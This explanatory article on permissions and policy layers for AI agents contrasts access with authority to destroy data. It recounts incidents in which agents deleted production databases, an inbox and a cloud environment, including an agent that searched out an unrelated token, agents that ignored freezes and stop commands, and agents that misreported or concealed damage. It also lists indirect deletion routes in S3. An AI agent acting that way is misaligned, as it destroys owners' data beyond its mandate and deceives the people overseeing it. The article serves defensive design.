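# Access to a system and authority to destroy what is in it: permissions and policy layers for AI agents

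## What is the difference between access to a system and authority to destroy what is in it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software through tools. People use agents to sort email, repair code, query business databases and run the servers behind websites. All of these tasks require access, which in practice means an account, password or key that makes the other system respond. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may use a system and what they may do there. It is about half a century older than today's agents and took much of its vocabulary from the shared mainframes of the 1960s and 1970s. Many systems carefully check who is making a request, but then treat a request to delete everything much like a request to look something up. This old weakness matters more now that language models hold accounts.

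A caller has access to a system if the system will respond to its requests. It has authority to destroy something in the system only if someone with the right to decide has agreed that it may remove or ruin that particular thing for that particular purpose. A cleaner with the key to an office could shred the files in it, but having the key doesn't give her permission to do so.

### One tool call, from the model to the database

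Suppose a shop's sales manager asks an agent which customers have not ordered since January. The model cannot reach the shop's database itself. It produces only text, so it requests data by writing a tool call, a structured request to run an operation with given arguments. Here the tool might be named "run_query", and its argument might be a line of SQL, the command language of most business databases. The harness, the program that runs the model, picks the tool call out of the text and passes it on. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024), a common standard for connecting models to tools, client software sends a "tools/call" message to a server that offers the tool. The current specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call.

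The request then arrives at an API (application programming interface), the set of entry points through which one program calls another. The request carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that the receiving system accepts as proof of who is calling. Authentication establishes who the caller is, usually by matching the token to a known account. Authorisation decides whether that caller may perform this operation on this resource, depending on the credential's scope, the set of resources and operations it gives access to. If the request passes both checks, the API server sends the SQL to the database, which has its own accounts and permissions. The API server often logs in there with a single account for all its callers, so the database cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of the shop's website. The rows return by the same route, and the harness passes them to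 the model as text.

Suppose the argument changes from a SELECT statement, which reads data, to "DELETE FROM customers", which empties the table. Authentication gives the same result, since the tool, the credential and the caller are the same. Only an authorisation check can distinguish the two requests, and only if somebody has defined the scope down to single operations. If the scope allows every operation on the database, the customer records are deleted. The reply would not reveal the problem either. TinyFish, a software vendor, points out in its newsletter that the result of a tool call reports what happened, but not whether the action was authorised.

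### What a permission has to state

A permission specifies which principal may perform which operation on which resource, and under what conditions. The principal is the person, program or agent on whose authority a request is made. A grant can be written as (p, o, r, c), for principal, operation, resource and condition. The system should let p perform o on r only if it holds a grant that matches all three and whose condition c is true at that moment. For example, "The reporting agent may read the customers table on weekdays" is a complete grant.

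As early as 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a permission as "a particular form of allowed access" and gave reading, as contrasted with writing, as an example. The paper also described conditions on access, such as a file that people may open only on weekdays between nine and four, or one that can be changed only if two users agree. But its glossary defines "authorize" as "to grant a principal access to certain information", which includes a principal and a resource but no operation.

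Everyday speech often leaves out the operation. "The agent can use the database" names the agent and the database but doesn't say what the agent may do there. If nobody specifies that, the software's default applies, and the default is often every operation the software supports. This can allow far more than the task requires. A database with 40 tables and five operations (read rows, add rows, change rows, delete rows, and drop the whole table) has 200 pairs of operation and table. An agent answering a sales manager's question needs perhaps two of them, reading customers and reading orders. Of the other 198, 80 let the agent delete rows or tables, and another 40 let it overwrite existing data.

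Ugochukwu (2026), in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, also complains that companies connecting agents to their software authorise whole integrations ("this agent can call the Railway API") when they should authorise single operations. He would let a billing agent issue refunds only up to $1,000 and only to customers in its own region, rather than give it a broad right to write to the billing system. He traces most agent failures to integration-level authorisation, with the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 as his main case. He gives no count of failures by cause, so "most" is his own judgement.

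### Destructive and irreversible actions

A destructive action removes or overwrites a resource, or makes it unusable. An irreversible action has an effect that nobody can undo with the means at hand. People probably use the words interchangeably because the two often occur together. But an action can be destructive and still reversible, such as deleting a file that has a sound backup, or irreversible without destroying anything, such as sending an email.

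An agent can also destroy data without using a command with "delete" in its name. If it saves an empty document over the only copy of a report, it has destroyed the report. An SQL UPDATE that sets every customer's address to blank keeps every row but erases all the addresses. Encrypting a disk and then losing the key removes no data, but the owner can no longer read it, just as if it had been deleted.

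Some systems distinguish adding data from destroying it. In Google Cloud's storage service, a program with the "create" permission can add objects, but it also needs the "delete" permission to replace an existing one. According to the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), tool providers can label a tool's changes as destructive or additive, and software should assume the worst of any tool without a label. These labels are only hints, and a dishonest provider can set them however it likes. Each label also applies to a whole tool rather than to individual calls. A tool like "run_query" can read or destroy data depending on its argument, so the only safe label for it is "destructive", even though nearly every call may be harmless.

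Gmail's permissions instead depend mainly on whether a deletion can be undone. A message in the trash can be recovered for 30 days, but Nylas, a vendor of email software, explains that the batch-delete command skips the trash and erases messages at once. Google reserves that kind of deletion for the widest Gmail scope and tells developers to request that scope only if their application needs to bypass the trash. The narrower "modify" scope lets a program read, compose and send mail, but not bypass the trash to delete messages permanently. An agent with that scope could still move an entire inbox to the trash, but the owner would have 30 days to notice and recover the messages.

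The phrase "with the means at hand" implies that whether an action is irreversible depends on who is trying to undo it, with what tools, and how soon. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had tampered with a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant had also taken another customer off a waiting list and could not put them back. The gym's staff may well have been able to, but for the assistant and its user the removal was irreversible. Even if the staff could restore the customer's place, doing so after the class had started would be of little use.

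So irreversible actions can't be identified from a fixed list of commands. Someone who knows what backups exist and who can reach them has to work this out for each system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and match the safeguards to the result.

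### Reading, writing and deleting are not rungs of a ladder

Permission to delete data doesn't always include permission to read it, so permissions can't be ranked on a single scale from reading to writing to deleting, and an agent with little access is not necessarily safe. In Saltzer and Schroeder's opening example, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel reservations for people whose names he can supply, but may not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. He can therefore remove records that he cannot browse. Saltzer and Schroeder also note that an intruder can change stored information without ever seeing it.

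Write access without read access is as useful as the reverse. Hunter and Porter (2018), in *Google Cloud Platform for Developers*, describe a role that can create objects in storage but not view them, and recommend it for services that only deliver data. Because this access is append-only, someone who takes over the account can still do harm by adding false records, but can't destroy the true ones.

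Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage roles and permissions* lists two other roles that can't be ranked as higher and lower. One has permission to create, delete, list and update, and the other to read, delete and list, so neither set contains the other. The one-line descriptions are more worrying, because neither mentions deletion. Google describes the first role as able to create objects but not read them, and the second as able to read objects but not write them. An administrator who relied on the second description to set up a read-only account would give it the power to delete every object in the folder.

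"Write access" is also ambiguous. Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* lists creating, deleting and restoring objects as separate permissions, but one of the older roles on the same page combines creating, overwriting and deleting. The Australian guidance describes a plausible hypothetical scenario in which such a combination causes harm. An organisation gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. Nobody had decided that a patching agent should be able to erase the evidence of an intrusion, but its write access included that power.

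### Ability, credential and mandate

Any deletion by an agent raises three separate questions: does the agent have a tool and a route to send the request, does its credential allow the deletion, and did the principal authorise it for this task?

The verb "authorise" has two meanings here, which causes some of the confusion. A system authorises an action by applying rules that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose, while a person authorises an agent by deciding about the work in front of her. Saltzer and Schroeder separated the two by calling an act unauthorised if whoever controls the information does not want it to happen. Whether it also breaks the rules built into the system is secondary. By that definition, a deletion can be unauthorised even if it passed every check. They thought the biggest complication in a shared system was that the intruder may be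 an otherwise legitimate user, and an agent with a valid credential is such a user.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few messages without asking. The deleted messages turn out to be promotions. The credential allowed the agent to delete messages, but Emily had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues consider it wrong for an agent to exceed its authority, whether or not anything of value is lost. They score agents on this basis in a benchmark where 19.2% of runs went beyond what the principal had authorised.

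In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a problem like Emily's, but worse. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told an OpenClaw agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. He writes that the real inbox was too large for the instruction that had worked in the trial, and mentions "compaction effects". In compaction, a harness condenses the earlier part of a session that has grown too long for the model, and an instruction can drop out. Yue's limit existed only in the conversation, and the agent's access to the inbox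 included deletion the whole time.

If Emily's agent had held only Gmail's read-only scope, Google's servers would have refused any request to delete. That scope would have been right for making suggestions, but Emily presumably wants the agent to carry out the list once she has approved it, and the servers would refuse those deletions too. The convenient remedy is to grant the wider scope at the start. The credential then allows deletion throughout the task, although Emily authorizes it only when she approves the list.

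An agent may also be able to do less than its credential permits. For example, a token may carry deletion rights while the harness gives the model only a search tool. This protects the data as long as the agent has no other way to reach the system. But an agent that can run arbitrary commands and read the file where the token is stored can make the deletion request itself.

### Is this only least privilege?

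A security engineer may object that the principle of least privilege has covered this since 1975. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody has misused a privilege. An agent that only has to suggest emails does not need to delete them, so the principle already forbids giving it permission to do so.

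The objection is correct as far as it goes. Applying the principle strictly to each of the four parts of a grant would have prevented the Emily case and the patching case. But someone told only to "grant no more than the task needs" still has to work out where to look for the excess. The distinction between access and authority to destroy points them to the operation, which the phrase "access to the database" leaves unspecified. It is harder to say whether the operation is the part people most often leave too wide. Ugochukwu thinks it is, but the Australian guidance's examples of broad permissions are a calendar bot that sees everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and in both the excess is in the resources. Under that guidance, organisations should limit grants to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, with none of the three singled out. Still,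 excess permission to read may expose data but leaves it in place, whereas a grant that allows too many operations can let an agent destroy it.

Least privilege also depends on which permissions a system offers. Gmail, for example, has no scope that lets an agent archive mail but not delete it, because "modify" covers both archiving and moving messages to the trash. An owner can therefore follow least privilege by granting the smallest sufficient scope and still give the agent a power that the task does not need.

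An engineer can read a payroll script and list every operation it will perform, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Owners who cannot predict the steps tend to grant broad permissions so that the work does not stall.

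The principle is hardest to apply when the task itself includes deletion. An agent told to remove duplicate customer records needs permission to delete rows from the customers table. That permission names one principal, one operation and one table, all of which the task requires, but it also allows the agent to delete every customer record the shop has. Limiting the agent to duplicates takes the fourth part of the permission, the condition, which somebody has to write for this task before the agent starts.

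## How have AI agents with valid access destroyed data?

In the best-documented cases so far, each agent sent its requests with a credential that the receiving system accepted, and the system carried them out. The owners learned only afterwards that the credential covered more than they had thought, or that a limit they relied on existed only as a sentence in a chat.

### PocketOS and the token for domain names

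PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations, payments and customer records. It rented its servers and database storage from Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using a coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the event.

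The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database's files. It needed a token for Railway's API to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request containing the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. The volume held the database for production, the live system that customers depend on. Railway's API asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

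The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway had warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

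By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, according to a message from Crane reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovery used. For three days Crane had no means of reversing the deletion himself, but Railway was able to.

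Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of his services, and that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every one is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this token had account-wide scope, the broadest of several levels. A customer could instead create a token for one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to one environment. But he concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

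Abdelwahab's list of token types contradicts Crane on environments and resources, but Crane's complaint about operations seems to stand. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as reaching fewer projects or environments, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. PocketOS presumably needed its custom domains in production, so a token limited to staging would have protected the live database but been useless for work on those domains. A token limited to production would have suited that work better but might still have been able to delete the volume.

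The request passed both of the usual checks because the token was genuine and its scope included the operation. Abdelwahab says the API treated the request as it would have treated one from a person's command line or an automated build. Nothing checked whether a token made for domain names should be used to delete storage, or whether anyone had asked for the deletion. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since extended that delay to the API.

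Crane relies heavily on the "confession" in his title. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rule against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted concerns "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program for tracking versions of code), so read literally, it might not cover a storage volume. The explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes something that fits the session so far, which may not match what produced the action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent's own account insufficient for settling a claim, partly because investigators of another incident found agents altering their own records. The request itself is firmer evidence,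 and Crane and Abdelwahab both print it.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in one region could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their AWS spending. Two months later, the Financial Times blamed an AI agent. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The agent reportedly concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

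Amazon published a rebuttal the following day. The company attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on while working) with broader permissions than expected.

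Amazon's response refutes less of the newspaper's story than its tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. The report of the deletion therefore rests on anonymous sources, but nobody has publicly contradicted them. The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

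Amazon's explanation of "user error" and the newspaper's account of a rogue agent can both be true. Someone gave the role too many permissions, and the agent then chose a drastic action that the role allowed. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. But excess permissions do harm only when someone or something uses them, and engineers who know what a service is for will often look for a smaller repair first.

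The role's permissions allowed the change. No second person had approved it, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The engineer may have approved Kiro's own request for authorisation, or may have switched such requests off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, which fits the second possibility somewhat better.

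None of these accounts mentions lost data, and Amazon says the event did not affect its storage or database services. If the agent did delete the environment, it destroyed a running service that engineers could rebuild.

### Limits that existed only in the conversation

Crane and the AWS engineer had credentials broader than they realised. In two other cases, the owner had clearly told the agent in advance not to act.

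Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

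The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a real freeze impossible to enforce, and the agent could still run commands whatever the user had typed. SaaStr had also assumed that the application used separate databases for development and live data, but there was only one. An agent building an application has good reason to create and drop tables in a test database, but here the same connection led to the real records. The platform had set up that connection for development work, so the database accepted it.

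After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply not have known. But SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done. An owner who believes such a false statement may stop looking for a copy that still exists.

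Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Replit now prevents the agent from modifying the production database and lets it read only a copy. The agent can still change the production database indirectly. When the owner publishes a new version of the application, Replit applies to production any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval.

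In the other case, an OpenClaw agent cleared out the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta director, in February 2026, although she had told it to wait for her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, and Yue ran hers on a small computer at home. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the session, in which the agent was running commands against her Gmail account. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At six in the evening Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands.

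Yue blames compaction for dropping her instruction, which is plausible, but she didn't present it as the whole answer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all of those she could find beforehand, but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why her later messages had no effect, since they were new. The harness may not have passed them to the model while the commands ran, or the model may have received them and carried on.

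The size of the loss is also uncertain. TechBriefly put it at more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds", in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "attempted to delete emails". If the commands moved messages to the trash, as the comment suggests, Yue had 30 days to recover them.

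Gmail accepted the agent's credential, which allowed the agent to remove mail. Yue had no safeguard outside the conversation to hold each deletion until she approved it. Compaction could not have dropped such a safeguard, because the model would not have had to remember it. Yue also had no working way to stop the agent from her phone.

### What larger collections of reports add

Crane lists several earlier mishaps with Cursor and concludes that they form a pattern. An angry customer's list can't establish a pattern, but two research groups have looked for one more systematically.

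*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing a filesystem. The reports cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) are GitHub issues, which are complaints and requests that users post publicly on a software project's page. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers removed duplicates and any report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

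Confirmed harm appeared in 158 of the reports, and a demonstrated, working attack in another 49. The impact figures cover these 207 reports, excluding unknown values. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, cut files down to zero bytes or replaced real data with invented data. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys 17%. Blocking every command with "delete" in its name would therefore not have prevented the overwriting.

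Of the cases where the reports show whether the victim could undo the harm, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss), 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Harm spread beyond the folder the agent was working on in 42% of cases.

Agents were poor at reporting the damage. Among the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, made false statements about what had happened in 11%, and acknowledged the harm and apologised in only 21%, so Lemkin's experience was not unusual. Most users (83%) noticed the harm themselves at once.

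Zhong and colleagues, who also built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review, went back to all 290 reports to look for causes. They found the model at fault in 168, and traced others to weak safeguards in the harness or to users who approved everything. Some of the 168 had more than one model-side cause.

| What the model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted archived or renamed |
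| Went beyond the task | 50 | Deleted a whole project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Acknowledged a rule and then acted against it |
| Lost an instruction | 28 | Worked on after compaction had removed a rule from a long session |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which that sign stands for |
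| Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 | Obeyed commands planted in a web page or project file |

Attackers' instructions played a part in only 21 of the 168 reports, so most of the model's failures happened during ordinary work. The failures in the two rows about instructions look alike to the user but need different remedies. A better model might ignore fewer rules, but Zhong and colleagues observe that a better model alone can't solve the problem when a rule is no longer in its context, which is the failure Yue describes.

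The wrong-goal and beyond-the-task rows bear most directly on authority. In both, the agent typically had every permission it used, but the user had authorised a different or smaller action. A file permission that allows archiving usually allows deletion too, since moving a file means removing it from its old location. The operating system has no record of which action the user asked for.

The second study, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), looks at coding assistants more broadly. It started from 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 widely used models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described real safety failures, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them. The study covers harm during normal use and excludes malicious users. Each issue can have several labels. The most common label, with 221 issues, is violating a constraint or instruction.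 Destructive operations come next with 134, about a quarter of the confirmed issues, and in 100 issues an agent got around an access control.

Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation narrowly, as an irreversible command that permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. In one example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code that had taken 23 days to produce. But they count 170 incidents that led to data loss, so in at least 36 of these the data was lost in some other way. This agrees with the large share of overwriting in the filesystem study.

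Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. More than 65% occurred while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, the kind of work the PocketOS agent was doing. People don't usually think of these tasks as dangerous, and an owner who took special care only when a request contained the word "delete" would have missed them. None of the 185 academic papers they reviewed on the safety of AI-written code dealt with destructive operations.

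### Why public reports cannot yield a rate

These numbers don't give the probability that an agent will destroy something, because nobody knows how many sessions the public reports came from. A hundred deletions would be a disastrous rate in a thousand sessions but a very low one in a billion. Nor is 134 out of 16,586 a failure rate, since the larger number counts GitHub issues of every kind, including feature requests.

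The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected can't be used to determine which product is more destructive. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 97 of them, and GitHub's Copilot for 28. Claude Code may be more destructive, but the difference could also be because it has more users who let it work unattended, or because its page for complaints is busier.

Even the shares within a collection are somewhat distorted. A user will notice a missing home directory and probably complain, but a leaked password may never be discovered, so the true share of leaks could be well above 17%. People also have less reason to report a file they restored in a minute, which would inflate the unrecoverable share. Both collections rely heavily on GitHub, where programmers report problems, and someone whose agent deleted the wrong emails is unlikely to file an issue there.

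The two sets of counts also can't be added together, because both draw on GitHub issues about some of the same products and may include the same events. The filesystem study doesn't cover the kinds of systems that the agents' commands reached in the PocketOS, AWS, Replit and OpenClaw cases, which were cloud services, databases and mailboxes.

Measuring how often agents destroy data without authorisation would require counting their destructive actions and judging whether the principal had authorised each one. The companies that run agents could probably count the actions from their logs. Judging authorisation is harder, because a log can record that an agent deleted a volume with a valid token but may contain nothing about what the volume's owner wanted.

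## How do existing permission systems and the law treat deletion?

The token that PocketOS's agent found and the role that the AWS engineer was using both allowed more than their owners expected. This mistake is easy to make, partly because systems grant the right to delete in different ways. Some make it a separate permission that an administrator can withhold, while others include it with write access or ownership, and an owner has to know this before she can keep it from an agent.

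### Files and folders

The traditional permission scheme of Unix systems, such as Linux and macOS, has no separate permission for deleting a file. Every file and directory (folder) has settings for reading, writing and executing. A directory is in effect a list of names that point to files, and deleting a file means removing its name from that list. The system therefore checks whether the user or program may write to the directory, and ignores the file's own settings.

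Marking a report read-only doesn't stop anyone who can write to its folder from deleting it. The usual delete command prompts for confirmation before removing a read-only file, but the system doesn't require this, and a single option turns the prompt off. Conversely, a user who can write to the file but not to its folder can't delete the report, though he can erase its contents.

This scheme causes trouble in shared folders such as /tmp, where programs keep temporary files and every user needs write permission. On Unix, an administrator can set a flag on the directory, called the "sticky bit", so that only a file's owner, the directory's owner or the system's administrator can delete or rename the file. The flag is little help against a coding agent that runs under the user's own account, because the system treats the agent as the owner of the user's files.

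Windows has a "Delete" permission for individual files and folders, and a "Delete subfolders and files" permission for the folder that contains them. A user or program needs only one of the two to delete a file, so denying Delete on the file doesn't stop someone who holds the folder's permission. NFSv4, a protocol for sharing files over a network, has the same pair of rights, and its specification recommends that servers allow a deletion if either right permits it.

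Where deletion is a separate right, an administrator can let an agent edit files but not delete them. In Windows, the administrator would grant the preset "Write" permission rather than "Modify", which includes deletion. This can break ordinary work, since many programs save a document by writing a new file and deleting the old one. That is probably one reason people grant Modify so freely.

### PostgreSQL and the powers of an owner

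PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has three commands that a layperson might call deleting. DELETE removes the rows that match a condition, or every row if the command gives none. TRUNCATE empties a whole table at once, and DROP removes the table itself. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, lists DELETE and TRUNCATE as separate privileges that an owner can grant to other roles. DROP is not on the list because the right to destroy a table comes with ownership, and the owner cannot grant or revoke it separately. The owner is normally the role that created the table, and members of the owning role can inherit the right.

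PostgreSQL developers noticed in August 2005 that a separate TRUNCATE privilege could surprise administrators. Under the SQL standard, an administrator could grant every privilege on a table, then revoke INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE to make it read-only for other users. If those users still had a TRUNCATE privilege, they could empty the table. On the developers' mailing list, Koizar suggested that revoking DELETE should also revoke TRUNCATE. PostgreSQL treats the two as separate privileges today, so an administrator has to remember to revoke both.

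Table ownership is the larger risk for anyone who connects an agent. A web application often creates its own tables during installation, so the account it uses owns them. An agent that borrows this account can drop every table, even if someone has revoked the account's DELETE privilege. According to begriffs' *GRANT*, a copy of another page of the manual, an owner may revoke some of its own privileges for safety but cannot revoke its right to drop the table. To keep the agent from dropping tables, an administrator can create them under one role and have the agent log in under another that is not a member of the first.

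### Named operations and denials in the cloud

Cloud providers divide permissions much more finely. Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, keeps files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* lists the permissions each operation requires. An administrator writes policies that allow or deny named operations on named buckets or objects.

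AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user, which has full access (AWS, 2025). Any other request succeeds only if some policy allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. Within one account, the permission can come from a policy attached to either the caller or the resource. If an administrator only leaves deletion out of an agent's policy, another policy could still allow it, so ruling it out requires an explicit denial.

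Suppose a shop keeps its sales reports in a bucket named "shop-reports". Its administrator wants an agent to read and write them but not delete them, and attaches this policy to the agent's role:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
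      "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/*" }
  ]
}
```

The date identifies the version of the policy language. The slash and asterisk at the end of each resource name stand for every object in the bucket. The policy denies two operations because S3 can keep old versions of an object, and deleting a particular version requires a separate permission.

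If the agent asks to read a report, the "Allow" statement matches and the request succeeds. If it asks to delete one, the "Deny" statement matches and S3 refuses. The deletion would fail even without the denial, because nothing in the policy allows it. But if a colleague later attached a policy to the bucket that allowed the agent's role every S3 operation, only the denial would prevent the agent from deleting reports.

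### What the policy leaves open

The agent can still destroy any report by saving an empty file under the same name. S3's PutObject permission, unlike Google Cloud's "create" permission, covers replacing an object as well as creating one. S3 can keep the earlier contents as an old version, but this feature is off by default, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*.

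A policy can also forbid replacement. A program can add an "If-None-Match" header to its upload, which makes S3 store the object only if the name is free. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* gives examples of policies that require this header, under which an agent can add reports but not revise them.

If the agent's job includes revising objects, the administrator can require the "If-Match" header instead. The agent must then supply the ETag, an identifier for the object's current contents, and S3 refuses the upload if the contents have since changed, which protects a colleague's recent edits. But an agent that has just read a report knows its ETag and can still replace the report with a blank page. Since September 2025, a policy has been able to require the same check for deletions (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets*, 2025).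 This has the same weakness, because the check establishes which contents the caller is deleting but not whether anyone agreed to the deletion.

Expiry rules are a less obvious danger. A bucket can have a "lifecycle configuration" that deletes objects once they reach a certain age, and AWS's *Expiring objects* explains that a new rule also applies to objects already in the bucket. Without versioning, the deletion is permanent. A caller who set a rule to expire everything after one day could empty an old archive without sending a delete request. S3 itself carries out these deletions, and even a bucket policy that denies all actions to everybody can't stop them.

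For this reason AWS's *PutBucketLifecycle* advises anyone who wants to prevent deletions to deny PutLifecycleConfiguration along with the two delete permissions. An administrator could easily miss it by denying only permissions whose names begin with "Delete". S3 requires PutLifecycleConfiguration even for removing a lifecycle configuration. The permission also applies to the bucket, not the objects inside, so adding it to the "Deny" statement above, which covers only objects, would have no effect.

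An agent can also cause deletions through expiration rules that already exist. Some rules apply to objects with a particular tag, a label that users attach for sorting or billing. If the shop expires everything tagged "temporary", an agent that is allowed to edit tags can get a report deleted by adding that tag. S3 checks the tags again before it deletes, so somebody who notices in time can save the report by removing the tag. Other rules apply to objects whose names begin a certain way. If the shop expires files under "logs/" after a year and an agent saves the only copy of a report there, the report will be lost when the year is up.

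If the shop encrypts the reports with a key from AWS's key management service, deleting that key also makes them unreadable. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the key doesn't work but an authorised user can still cancel the deletion. The service keeps no record of how much data a key has encrypted. An agent told to delete unused keys to save money would have to infer from past activity whether a key is still needed, and it could easily be wrong about the key to an archive that people open once a year.

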